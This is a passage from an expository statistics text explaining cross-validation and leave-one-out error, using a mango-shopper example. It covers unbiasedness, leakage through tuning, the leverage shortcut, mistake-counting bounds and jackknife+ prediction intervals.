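With 200 mangoes, ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models on 180 mangoes each and is unbiased for $r(180)$, while five-fold is unbiased for $r(160)$. Setting $K=n$ gives leave-one-out, which trains 200 models and is unbiased for $r(199)$. If $K$ does not divide $n$, the training sets differ in size, and the estimate is unbiased for a weighted average of the risks at those sizes. For example, if the shopper splits ten mangoes into blocks of four, three and three and averages the three block averages, the expected value is $\frac13r(6)+\frac23r(7)$.

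Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, state that for independent data, if every split trains on $m$ points, the expected estimate is the average risk at size $m$, for any algorithm and any choice of splits. With 200 mangoes, for instance, the shopper could leave out every possible pair in turn, which would take 19,900 rounds of training, or she could leave out just one pair. Both estimates have expectation $r(198)$, so only a lower variance can justify the extra training.

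### Predicting a weight from ten others

The first example of optimism used the average weight of ten mangoes to predict the weight of each. If we measure the weights in units that make their variance 1, we can give every quantity in the argument an exact value. Let the weights $Z_1,\dots,Z_{10}$ be i.i.d., let the algorithm predict their average $\bar Z$, and let the loss be squared error. Each error below has mean zero, so its expected square is its variance.

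For the risk, let $\bar Z_m$ be the average of $m$ weights and $Z$ a new weight. They are independent, with variances $1/m$ and 1, so the variance of their difference is the sum:

$$r(m)=\mathbb{E}(Z-\bar Z_m)^2=1+\frac1m.$$

This gives $r(10)=1.1$ and $r(9)=1+\frac19\approx1.111$.

The optimism formula has already given 0.9 for the training error. A direct calculation agrees, since $Z_i-\bar Z$ is nine tenths of $Z_i$ minus one tenth of each of the other nine weights:

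$$\mathbb{E}(Z_i-\bar Z)^2=\left(\frac9{10}\right)^2+9\left(\frac1{10}\right)^2=\frac{81+9}{100}=0.9.$$

To compute the leave-one-out error, the shopper predicts each $Z_i$ with the average of the other nine, $\bar Z_{-i}$, which is independent of $Z_i$ and has variance $\frac19$. Each squared error has expectation $1+\frac19\approx1.111$, and so does the average of all ten.

| Quantity | Expected value |
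|---|---|
| Training error | 0.9 |
| Average risk with all ten, $r(10)$ | 1.1 |
| Average risk with nine, $r(9)$ | 1.111 |
| Leave-one-out error | 1.111 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, and $r(8)$ | 1.125 |
| Two-fold cross-validation, and $r(5)$ | 1.2 |

In this example the leave-one-out error is a fixed multiple of the training error. Since $\bar Z=\frac1{10}Z_i+\frac9{10}\bar Z_{-i}$, we have $Z_i-\bar Z_{-i}=\frac{10}9(Z_i-\bar Z)$. Leaving a mango out multiplies its error by $\frac{10}9$ and its squared error by $\frac{100}{81}$, so the training error of 0.9 becomes a leave-one-out error of 1.111. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) gives the same result as $\frac{n}{n-1}s^2$, where $s^2$ is the usual sample variance with divisor $n-1$.

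It also follows that the ten leave-one-out errors, before squaring, always add up to zero, because deviations from an average do. Any nine of them therefore determine the tenth. Despite this dependence, the expected average of their squares is exactly $r(9)$.

The held-out loss also remains unbiased when the mangoes' weights are dependent, as long as they are exchangeable. Suppose every pair of weights has covariance $c$, for example because a wet season made all the mangoes heavier. Each error above is based on the difference between a single weight and an average of weights, so the shared variation cancels and every value in the table is multiplied by $1-c$. With $c=0.5$, the leave-one-out error and $r(9)$ both become 0.556.

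Most of the 1.111 is the variance of the new mango, which no prediction can remove. The remaining $\frac19$ is the algorithm's error in estimating the mean. In *Cross-Validation Estimates IMSE*, Plutowski, Sakata and White make this split for neural networks fitted by least squares. They define the integrated mean squared error (IMSE) as the squared distance between the network's output and the true average response, averaged over inputs and training sets. They prove that the expected leave-one-out estimate equals the IMSE for training sets of size $n-1$ plus the noise variance. The noise variance is the same for every network, so it cancels when comparing two networks.

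### The order of the training points

Many learning algorithms are *symmetric*, meaning that the order of the training points does not affect the model. The sample mean is symmetric, and so is nearest neighbours, apart from ties. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is not symmetric, because it updates the model after each point or small batch and each update starts from the result of the previous one.

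Unbiasedness does not require a symmetric algorithm, meaning one that ignores the order of its training data. The swap put $Z_n$ in $Z_i$'s place. In practice, software deletes mango $i$ and closes the gap, so the algorithm receives $Z_1,\dots,Z_{i-1},Z_{i+1},\dots,Z_n$. An order-dependent algorithm can produce a different model from this list. But moving $Z_i$ to the end while the others keep their order is also a reordering of the full list, and exchangeability covers every reordering, so the expected loss is again $r(n-1)$.

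As an extreme case, suppose the algorithm predicts that a new mango will weigh the same as the last one in its list, ignoring the rest. The difference between a new weight and any earlier one has variance 2, so $r(m)=2$ for every $m$. With ten mangoes, the algorithm predicts each of the first nine, when left out, from the tenth, and the tenth from the ninth. Each of the ten terms has expectation 2, equal to the risk.

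The argument also covers an algorithm that makes random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights, if those choices are independent of the data. Once those choices are fixed, the algorithm is a deterministic function of its list, so the swap applies. We can then average over the random choices.

Symmetry helps show how close the leave-one-out error is likely to be to the risk of the fitted model. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules*, bound the expected squared difference between the two for symmetric rules. Their bound is small when the sample is large and removing one training point seldom changes the prediction at a new point. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, assume symmetry from the start and extend this kind of result to general bounded losses.

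These proofs rely on a symmetric algorithm because they square the leave-one-out error, which produces a term for every pair of mangoes. With a symmetric algorithm, the terms for all pairs have the same expectation, so it is enough to study what happens when mango 1 or mango 2 is missing. With the algorithm that copies the last mango, deleting the last mango always changes the model but deleting the first never does, so no single deletion can represent the others. A proof for such an algorithm would have to keep track of positions. Alternatively, shuffling the training points before each round of training restores symmetry on average.

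### Keeping the held-out point out of training

People most often break the premise that the algorithm has no access to the held-out point. In an example from Rakhlin and colleagues, restated here with mangoes, access to that single point makes the largest possible difference to the loss. Suppose every mango at the market is good, and the algorithm lists the exact colour and softness of each training mango and calls a mango good only if it matches an entry on the list. Its training error is 0, but its population risk is 1 because a new mango never matches an old one exactly. Leave-one-out also gives 1 on every sample. If the left-out mango stayed on the list, its loss would be 0.

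Real leaks are usually less obvious, and the most common cause is tuning. Suppose the labels of ten mangoes are fair coin flips and the shopper is choosing between two rules, "all good" and "all bad". Neither rule learns from data, so its leave-one-out error is the share of the ten mangoes it gets wrong. She picks the rule with the lower leave-one-out error and reports that error as her estimate. That rule is wrong only on mangoes with the less common label, which turns up 3.77 times on average, so she reports 0.377 on average even though both rules have a risk of 0.5.

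The mangoes are still symmetric here, so the expected loss on mango $i$ still equals the expected loss on mango $n$. But we can no longer treat mango $n$ as new, because its label was used in choosing the rule that is scored on it. We therefore can't use its loss in place of the loss on a mango from outside the sample. Training error fails as an estimate of population risk for the same reason.

To fix this, the shopper should treat the choice of rule as part of the algorithm. For each mango, she picks the rule that does better on the other nine and scores it on the one she left out. The swap argument now applies to the whole procedure, so the expected error is $r(9)=0.5$. If six mangoes are good and four bad, "all good" does better on the remaining nine whichever mango she omits, and she gets the four bad ones wrong, for an error of 0.4. If the split is five and five, omitting a mango of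 either kind leaves a majority of the other kind, so she is wrong all ten times and the error is 1. An even split has probability $\frac{252}{1024}\approx0.246$, and counting its error as 1 instead of 0.5 raises the average from 0.377 to 0.5.

The only possible results are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The estimate is unbiased for 0.5 but never equals it. It is 0 when all ten labels agree, which happens with probability 1/512. Nedelko (2014) warns in *Exact and empirical estimation of misclassification probability* that a leave-one-out error of zero is no reason to expect the classifier to make no mistakes on new objects.

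Wang and Zou, in *Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error*, compare the two ways of scoring a tuned model. The "plug-in" estimate is the lowest leave-one-out error found during tuning, and the "honest" estimate comes from repeating the tuning without each held-out point. In 500 simulated repetitions with samples of 100 to 300 points, they tuned two kinds of classifier over ten settings each. The plug-in estimate was too low on average, and the honest one had the smallest bias of the five estimators they tried. But the plug-in estimate varied less from sample to sample and had a slightly lower root mean squared error, so someone who wants the most accurate single number may reasonably accept some bias. The honest estimate also takes a lot of computation. With 100 points and ten settings, the obvious implementation trains about 99,000 models.

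Stone had already worked through a real case, using the orbits of 27 satellites to fit a formula for the Earth's gravitational field. The formula could have from one to sixteen coefficients, and leave-one-out error was lowest with eight, at 1.17. When Stone repeated the choice with each satellite left out in turn, the error rose to 1.63. The choice was still eight for 25 of the 27 satellites, and in those cases both calculations score the same model on the same satellite. The whole increase therefore came from the other two, Dial and Peole. When either was left out, nine coefficients looked best, but the nine-coefficient formula predicted the missing satellite much worse than the eight-coefficient one.

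A held-out point can affect training in ways other than tuning. Using all 200 mangoes to decide which features to keep, or when to stop training, breaks the premise in the same way. So does subtracting the average colour of all 200 before training, though one mango barely changes that average. It is safest to write down every step from the raw data to the final model and repeat them all without the held-out point.

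### From Larson to Geisser

Larson introduced the hold-out in a 1931 study of multiple regression in education. He split his sample at random into two halves, fitted the equation on one, and measured how much the correlation between predictions and outcomes shrank on the other. Stone reports that Larson drew statistically reckless conclusions from the size of the shrinkage, and that this provoked Wherry to devise what is now the standard adjusted correlation coefficient. In 1941 Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage, and its size depended strongly on how he built the predictor.

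Leaving out one case at a time came from work on classification in the 1960s. Arlot and Celisse report that Hills (1966) and Lachenbruch and Mickey (1968) used early forms of it to estimate error rates. Stone credits Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement of the method, also in 1968. Mosteller and Tukey described setting aside one case, optimising on the rest and testing on the case set aside, and remarked that doing this for every case "squeezes the data almost dry". They also worried about the work of repeating the full optimisation each time.

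The unbiasedness result is usually attributed to Luntz and Brailovsky (1969), *On estimation of characters obtained in statistical procedure of recognition*, published in a Soviet cybernetics journal. Later authors cite their theorem as showing that leave-one-out error is an "almost unbiased" estimator of the test error. *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) explains that the word "almost" is needed because the estimate is exactly unbiased for models trained on $n-1$ points instead of $n$. In the weight example, that is the difference between 1.111 and 1.1.

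Stone read his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973. He noted that the leave-one-out score strictly applies to samples of size $n-1$, but thought this a minor drawback given that the estimate was more realistic. His main innovation was to use the score to choose a predictor as well as to assess one, so he also had to work out how to assess the choice. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". Allen in 1974 and Geisser in 1975 arrived at leave-one-out independently. Geisser also introduced the version with $K$ blocks, to avoid training $n$ separate models.

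## Leave-one-out error: computing it and bounding it

For some algorithms, we can compute the leave-one-out error by training one model instead of $n$. When the shopper predicted each mango's weight by the average of all ten, the leave-one-out errors were the ordinary errors times $\frac{10}9$, and a similar shortcut works for every least squares regression. For many other algorithms, a good approximation takes little more computation than a single fit. We can also bound the average risk without training any models, by proving that no data set can produce more than a certain number of leave-one-out mistakes.

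### The leverage shortcut

Suppose the shopper fits a line by least squares to predict a mango's sugar content from the number of days since picking. She leaves out mango $i$, fits the line to the others, and gets the prediction $\hat y_{-i}$ for the missing mango. She then puts mango $i$ back with the label $\hat y_{-i}$ in place of its real label $y_i$. The line passes through this point, so the point adds nothing to the sum of squared errors. Since the line already minimises the sum over the other mangoes, it is also the least squares line for the altered data.

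This means that the leave-one-out fit and the full fit come from data sets that differ in one label. Least squares predictions are linear in the labels: $\hat y_i=\sum_j h_{ij}y_j$, where the weights $h_{ij}$ depend only on the inputs. Changing label $i$ from $\hat y_{-i}$ to $y_i$ moves the prediction at $i$ by $h_{ii}$ times the change, so

$$\hat y_i-\hat y_{-i}=h_{ii}\,(y_i-\hat y_{-i}).$$

Rearranging gives the shortcut:

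$$y_i-\hat y_{-i}=\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

The weight $h_{ii}$ is the *leverage* of point $i$, the amount by which its own prediction moves when its label moves by one unit. Leverage also determines the optimism of the training error, because the covariance between a label and its prediction is $\sigma^2h_{ii}$. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. In an average of ten, each mango has leverage $\frac1{10}$, which gives the factor $\frac{10}9$. For a line, the leverage is

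$$h_{ii}=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2},$$

so points far from the average input have the most. Here are five mangoes, for which the least squares line is $6+x$:

| Days since picking | Sugar (%) | Prediction | Error | Leverage | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.28 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0.22 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | −3 | 0.20 | −3.75 |
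| 10 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0.92 | 12.50 |

The mean squared error is 3.2 on the training data and 36.5 when each mango is left out in turn. Most of the increase comes from the ten-day mango, which seemed to fit well only because it pulled the line towards itself. Refitting without it gives the line $9.5-0.5x$, which predicts 4.5% sugar after ten days. This is 12.5 percentage points too low, which confirms the last entry. The squared leave-one-out errors sum to 182.3. Allen proposed this sum as a statistic in 1974 and called it PRESS, for predicted residual sum of squares.

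The derivation also covers ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, because the penalty does not involve the labels. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) list kernel ridge regression and smoothing splines among the other methods with such a shortcut. For a random forest, which averages decision trees each grown on a random part of the data, they suggest averaging only the trees grown without point $i$.

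If a model has enough coefficients to fit every label exactly, every error is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the shortcut gives $\frac00$. We can still find the answer by starting from ridge regression and shrinking its penalty to zero. Let $K$ be the matrix of inner products between the mangoes' feature vectors. With penalty $\lambda$, the error at $i$ and one minus its leverage both contain a factor $\lambda$, which cancels. As $\lambda\to0$, the leave-one-out error tends to

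$$\frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

*Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) gives such a formula for the smallest-coefficient solution that fits the training data exactly. Leave-one-out therefore still works on models with zero training error and takes only one fit.

### Approximate leave-one-out

Logistic regression has no exact shortcut, because its predictions are not linear in the labels. But removing one point usually changes the solution only slightly, so we can approximate the new solution by taking one step of Newton's method from the full solution. This step replaces the function to be minimised with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the starting point, and moves to the quadratic's minimum.

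Let $\hat z_i$ be the full model's linear score for mango $i$, before conversion into a probability. Let $\dot\ell_i$ and $\ddot\ell_i$ be the slope and curvature of the loss as a function of that score. The approximate leave-one-out score is

$$\tilde z_{-i}=\hat z_i+\frac{H_{ii}}{1-H_{ii}}\cdot\frac{\dot\ell_i}{\ddot\ell_i},$$

where $H_{ii}$ is a leverage computed with each point weighted by its curvature. For squared error the loss is already quadratic, so one Newton step is exact and the formula reduces to the leverage shortcut.

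We can check the approximation's accuracy on a logistic regression with no features, fitted to eight good mangoes and two bad ones. This model gives every mango a 0.8 probability of being good. If the shopper leaves out a good mango, the exact probability becomes $\frac79\approx0.778$, and the approximation gives 0.777. If she leaves out a bad one, the exact value is $\frac89\approx0.889$ and the approximation gives 0.875. The average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label) is 0.500 on the training data, 0.640 with exact leave-one-out and 0.617 with the approximation. With only ten mangoes, the approximation recovers more than four fifths of the gap between the training loss and the exact leave-one-out loss.

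When a model has about as many parameters as data points, each point matters more, and classical theory offers little reassurance that even exact leave-one-out is accurate. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020), in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error*, studied this case for regression with a penalty. They let the number of points $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ grow in a fixed ratio. If the loss is smooth and convex and the penalised problem has enough curvature, they prove

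$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat R_{\text{loo}}-R(\hat h)\big)^2\le\frac Cn,$$

where $\hat h$ is the model trained on all $n$ points and $C$ depends on the ratio $n/p$, the loss and the penalty. No better rate is possible in general, because even $n$ independent losses would have an average with variance proportional to $1/n$. The constant is another matter. They also ran simulations with logistic regression and a ridge penalty, with as many parameters as points:

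| Points and parameters | Mean squared difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0136 | 63.12 |
| 500 | 0.0026 | 12.62 |
| 1,100 | 0.0012 | 5.74 |

In the simulations with 100 points, the leave-one-out estimate typically differed from the risk by about 0.12. For comparison, always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The bound is more than 4,000 times too large, and using it to guarantee the accuracy seen at 100 points would take about 464,000 points. The theorem explains the rate at which the error shrinks, but the evidence that the error is small at practical sample sizes comes from the simulations. Combined with an earlier theorem by Rahnama Rad and Maleki, the result also shows that approximate leave-one-out converges to the risk at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

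### Counting mistakes on n+1 points

The swap argument showed that $r(n)$ equals the expected leave-one-out error on $n+1$ exchangeable points. If an algorithm makes at most $M$ leave-one-out mistakes on every possible data set of that size, then

$$r(n)\le\frac M{n+1}.$$

The count involves no probability, and nobody has to compute the leave-one-out error on any actual data.

In its simplest form, a *support vector machine* separates the good mangoes from the bad ones with the line that has the widest empty strip around it. The mangoes on the edges of the strip are the *support vectors*. Removing any other mango leaves the line where it was. Suppose instead that removing it made a wider strip possible. Moving the original line slightly towards the new one would already widen the strip, and if the move were small enough, the strip would not reach the removed mango. The original strip would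 then not have been the widest.

So a mango that is not a support vector, when left out, meets the same line as before, and that line classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can be misclassified, and

$$r(n)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_{n+1}]}{n+1},$$

where $N_{n+1}$ is the number of support vectors among $n+1$ mangoes. In the shopper's square there are at most three, unless more happen to lie exactly on the edges. If a line can always separate the mangoes, the average risk after training on 200 is therefore at most $\frac3{201}\approx0.015$. With more features the number can be larger, but the bound depends only on how many support vectors there are and not directly on how many features. Mukherjee, in *Lecture 19*, teaches bounds of this type as a way to save computation.

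When no line can separate the data, versions of the algorithm allow some mangoes inside the strip or on the wrong side, and all of those count as support vectors. The bound still holds, but it is never lower than the share of training mangoes the line misclassifies.

### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth designed an algorithm to make few leave-one-out mistakes. It works for any set of candidate rules with finite VC dimension $d$ (the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way), provided that one of the rules labels every mango correctly. Suppose each rule labels a mango good if it is browner than some threshold. A single mango can get either label, depending on the threshold. But no threshold labels the greener of two mangoes good and the browner one bad, so $d=1$.

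The algorithm looks at the features of all $n+1$ mangoes, including the new one, and lists every labelling of them that some rule produces. Each labelling is a vertex of a graph, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on exactly one mango. For three mangoes arranged from greenest to browniest, the threshold rules produce four labellings, which form a path:

$$\text{bad, bad, bad}\;-\;\text{bad, bad, good}\;-\;\text{bad, good, good}\;-\;\text{good, good, good}.$$

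If we know the labels of all the mangoes but one, either one or two labellings are possible. If there is one, the algorithm predicts it. If there are two, an edge joins them. The algorithm gives every edge a direction in advance and predicts the labelling that the edge points to. When mango $i$ is left out, the prediction is wrong exactly if an edge for mango $i$ leads away from the true labelling. The total number of leave-one-out mistakes is therefore the number of edges leading away from the true labelling.

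On the path, we can point every edge to the left, so that at most one edge leads away from any vertex. In practice this means predicting "bad" whenever the known labels leave a mango's quality open, and the only possible mistake is on the greenest good mango. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that, for any set of rules with VC dimension $d$, every part of the graph has at most $d$ times as many edges as vertices. It is then possible to direct the edges so that no more than $d$ lead away from any vertex, which gives

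$$r(n)\le\frac d{n+1}.$$

For the threshold rules this is $\frac1{n+1}$. A support vector machine that used colour alone would have two support vectors, one on each side of the gap, so its bound would be twice as large.

The edge directions must not depend on which mango is new. If the algorithm redirected the edges for each missing label, the number of mistakes would no longer equal the number of edges leaving one vertex.

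No algorithm can improve on the rate $d/n$ by more than a constant factor for every problem of this kind. In *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022) reach the same rate for the one-inclusion graph by an information-theoretic argument. They measure how much the model's losses on all $n+1$ mangoes reveal about which one was left out of training. If the model never errs on its training data, any mistake must be on the left-out mango. They prove that, for such models and losses between 0 and 1, $r(n)$ is at most the information that the losses give about the left-out mango's identity, divided by $\log(n+1)$, the maximum possible information. Earlier information-theoretic bounds were not known to reach the optimal rate.

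### A classifier that memorises

The one-inclusion graph works only if some candidate rule is always right. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy drop that requirement but still assume noise-free labels, meaning that mangoes with identical features always have the same label. Their bound uses the *combinatorial diameter* $D$, the largest number of distinct inputs on which two candidate rules disagree.

Suppose the only feature is a sticker that names the orchard. There are thousands of orchards, and each produces either only good mangoes or only bad ones. The candidate rules are blacklists of at most three orchards. Two blacklists disagree about at most six orchards, so $D=6$. If fifty orchards are bad, every blacklist makes mistakes.

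The algorithm remembers the quality of every orchard in the sample and predicts "good" for all others, as an empty blacklist would. When the shopper leaves out a mango, this prediction is wrong only if the mango is bad and no other mango in the sample comes from its orchard. So the mistakes all involve different orchards. The empty blacklist and the best blacklist $h^*$ disagree about at most $D$ of those orchards. On the rest, $h^*$ also predicts "good" and is also wrong. Hence, on every sample,

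$$\text{leave-one-out mistakes}\;\le\;D+\text{mistakes of }h^*\text{ on the }n+1\text{ mangoes}.$$

Taking expectations and dividing by $n+1$ gives

$$r(n)\le R(h^*)+\frac D{n+1}.$$

After 200 mangoes, the memorising shopper's average risk is at most 0.03 above that of the best blacklist. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy cite a result by Ben-David and Urner showing that, for some sets of rules, every algorithm that must return one of the rules can have an excess risk of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which shrinks much more slowly. The memoriser avoids this limit because its lookup table is not one of the candidate rules.

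Memorisation works here because the same orchards recur. If the features are exact colour and softness, a new mango never matches an old one. Two different lines across the square also disagree at infinitely many points, so $D$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

### Noisy labels

Neither the one-inclusion graph nor the memoriser can handle labels that are partly random. Choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes is the obvious alternative, but it can predict a left-out point badly, as it did for the shopper who chose between "all good" and "all bad" from an evenly split sample.

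Qian and Xu (2026), in *Leave-One-Out Prediction for General Hypothesis Classes*, replace the single best rule with a vote. For each left-out mango $i$ and each tolerance $t$, their algorithm collects every rule whose number of mistakes on the other mangoes is within $t$ of the minimum, and these rules vote on mango $i$. It repeats this for $t=1,2,\dots,24d\log n$ and takes the median of the results, which for good-or-bad labels is another majority vote. They call the method *median of level-set aggregation*, a level set being the group of rules that qualify at a given tolerance. For every data set, whatever its labels, they state that

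$$\hat R_{\text{loo}}\le 8\min_h\hat R_S(h)+\frac{200\,d\log n}n.$$

This is an *oracle inequality* because it compares the algorithm with the rule an oracle would choose after seeing all $n$ labels, including the ones hidden from the algorithm. The first term is a multiple of the oracle's error, and the second accounts for the additional error from not seeing the hidden labels.

The proof depends on how quickly the level sets grow. Removing one mango changes each rule's number of mistakes by at most one, so the voters at tolerance $t$ include every rule within $t-1$ of the minimum on the full data and no rule beyond $t+1$. If the larger of these two groups has at most twice as many members as the smaller, the votes for different mangoes come from almost the same rules. None of those rules makes many mistakes in total, so the votes don't either. The group can more than double only a limited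 number of times as $t$ grows, because it can't contain more labellings than the rules can produce, and a set of rules with VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings of $n$ points. The factor-of-two condition therefore holds for at least three quarters of the tolerances. The algorithm can't tell which ones, because that also depends on the hidden label, but it can use the median without identifying them.

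Both of Qian and Xu's constants should be doubled, to 16 and 400. They assume that a vote's loss is at most the average loss of the voters, and they incorrectly state that majority votes satisfy this. If 60% of the voters are wrong, the average loss is 0.6 but the majority vote's loss is 1. A majority vote can be wrong only if at least half the voters are wrong, so its loss is at most twice the average, and doubling the constants repairs the argument.

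Applying the corrected inequality to $n+1$ exchangeable points and taking expectations bounds the average risk:

$$r(n)\le16\,R(h^*)+\frac{400\,d\log(n+1)}{n+1}.$$

The first term comes from the fact that the lowest training error is, on average, no higher than $R(h^*)$. If the best rule errs on 10% of mangoes, the bound exceeds 1 and gives the shopper no information. Even if the best rule is perfect, the second term for straight lines ($d=3$) falls below 1 only with about 11,000 mangoes. The result matters mainly because it covers every set of rules with finite VC dimension and any amount of noise, which Qian and Xu say no earlier leave-one-out guarantee did. They also prove similar inequalities for bounded convex losses with finitely many rules, for density estimation and for logistic regression.

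### Prediction intervals from ranks

The symmetry between points, used so far only for averages, also determines the distribution of ranks. If $n+1$ numbers are exchangeable and there are no ties, the last one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.

*Conformal prediction* uses this to put an interval around a prediction. In the *split* version, the shopper trains a model on 150 mangoes and records the size of its error on each of 50 others. The error on a new mango is exchangeable with those 50, so the probability that it is no larger than the 46th smallest of them is at least $\frac{46}{51}\approx0.902$. Her interval, the prediction plus or minus that 46th error, therefore contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the algorithm or the population. The probability that an interval contains the true value is called its *coverage*. In general, using the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(k+1)\rceil$-th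 smallest of $k$ held-out errors gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

As with any hold-out, the shopper does not train the model on the 50 mangoes. The *full* version of conformal prediction trains on all of them. For each possible weight of the new mango, she adds the mango to the training set with that weight, trains a model, and checks whether the new mango's error ranks among the largest. The interval consists of the weights for which it does not. Coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$, but she has to train a model for every candidate weight. If the model can fit anything, its error is zero for every candidate weight, so no weight is excluded and the interval is infinitely long.

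The *jackknife* interval is centred on the prediction of the model trained on all $n$ points, and its width comes from the ranked leave-one-out errors. It usually works well, but it has no guarantee. As *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains, the full model is trained on one more point than the models that produced the errors, so its error on a new point isn't quite comparable with theirs. An extreme example is an algorithm that predicts the average weight if it has an odd number of training mangoes and one tonne if it has an even number. With 100 mangoes, each leave-one-out model is trained on 99, so the leave-one-out errors are all small, but the interval is centred on one tonne and never contains the weight of a mango.

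The *jackknife+* of Barber and colleagues repairs this by using only models trained on $n-1$ points. Each leave-one-out model makes its own prediction $\hat\mu_{-i}(x)$ for the new mango, and the shopper goes up and down from it by that model's error $R_i=|y_i-\hat\mu_{-i}(x_i)|$ on the mango it missed. The interval runs from the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of the lower values to the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the upper ones. Here it is for four mangoes, predicting each weight by the average of the others:

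| Left-out weight (g) | Prediction | Error | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 380 | 80 | 300 | 460 |
| 330 | 370 | 40 | 330 | 410 |
| 360 | 360 | 0 | 360 | 360 |
| 450 | 330 | 120 | 210 | 450 |

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $n=4$, the interval runs from the smallest lower value, 210 grams, to the largest upper value, 460 grams. The ordinary jackknife would give $360\pm120$, or 240 to 480 grams. For least squares, the argument behind the leverage shortcut also gives every $\hat\mu_{-i}(x)$ from a single fit, because leaving out a point is the same as changing its label.

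### Why the guarantee is 1−2α

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ interval has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$. Their proof sets up a tournament among the $n+1$ mangoes, including the new one. For each pair, they train a model on the other $n-1$ mangoes, and the mango on which the model has the larger error wins.

If the new mango's weight lies above the interval, it exceeds at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of the upper values. For each of those values, the model's error on the new mango is larger than its error on the corresponding mango $i$, so the new mango wins that match. It also wins at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ matches if its weight lies below the interval. We call a mango *strange* if it has at least that many wins. The interval can miss only if the new mango is strange, and by exchangeability the new mango is as likely to be strange as any other.

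It remains to count how many strange mangoes there can be. With 99 training mangoes and $\alpha=0.1$, a strange mango wins at least 90 of its 99 matches and so fails to win at most 9. If there are $s$ strange mangoes, they play $s(s-1)/2$ matches among themselves, and somebody fails to win each one. Therefore

$$\frac{s(s-1)}2\le9s,$$

which gives $s\le19$. The new mango is strange with probability at most $\frac{19}{100}$, so coverage is at least 81%. The same calculation for general $n$ and $\alpha$ gives $s<2\alpha(n+1)$, and hence the guarantee of $1-2\alpha$.

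The factor of 2 arises because each match uses a different model. If one model scored all the mangoes, their errors would form a single ranking, and only the top 10 out of 100 could win 90 matches. With different models, the results can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nineteen mangoes can then all be strange if each beats nine of the other 18 and all 81 outside the group, for a total of 90 wins. Barber and colleagues construct an example with coverage of at most $1-2\alpha+6\sqrt{\log n/n}$, so no better general guarantee is possible for large samples. They also describe a wider interval with guaranteed coverage of $1-\alpha$, but in their experiments it was usually wider than necessary.

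This proof requires a symmetric algorithm, so renumbering the mangoes must renumber the results and change nothing else. The unbiasedness of the leave-one-out error did not require this, because we could reorder the list separately for each left-out point. Here, whether a mango is strange depends on all its matches at once, and no single reordering works for all of them. If the order of the training points affected the model, swapping mangoes 5 and 6 could change the winner of the match between mangoes 3 and 7. Since the new mango always comes last in the list, exchangeability would then no longer guarantee that it is as likely to be strange as the others. Shuffling the training points independently before each fit restores the symmetry. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, note that their framework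 for these intervals extends to randomised algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent.

In practice, coverage is usually close to $1-\alpha$. Barber and colleagues simulated least squares with 100 training points, between 5 and 200 features, and a target coverage of 90%. The jackknife+ stayed near 90% throughout. The jackknife's coverage was also near 90% for most numbers of features, but it fell to about 50% at 100 features, where removing one point can change the fit drastically. With 100 or more features, intervals based on training errors had zero width and zero coverage. On three real data sets, with 200 training points and three algorithms, both the jackknife and the jackknife+ had coverage very close to 90%.

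These percentages are averages over training sets, but a shopper has only one training set. Liang and Barber describe a construction by Bian and Barber (2023) in which a share of training sets close to $\alpha$ gives jackknife+ intervals that almost never contain the new value, while the rest give intervals that almost always do. Full conformal prediction can fail in the same way. Split conformal prediction avoids this failure if the data are i.i.d., because with $k$ held-out points its miss rate exceeds $\alpha+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2k}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For 50 held-out mangoes, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that threshold is 0.27. Liang and Barber prove that the jackknife+ is also reliable for most training sets if the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the training data barely change its predictions.

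## Which risk is estimated, and when the estimate is close to it

The shopper can read her leave-one-out error as an estimate of any of these quantities:

- $R(\hat h)$, the risk of the model $\hat h=A(S)$ that she trained on all $n$ mangoes.
- $\bar R=\frac1n\sum_i R(A(S_{-i}))$, the average risk of the $n$ models that she trained along the way.
- $r(n)$, the average risk of the algorithm over all training sets of size $n$.

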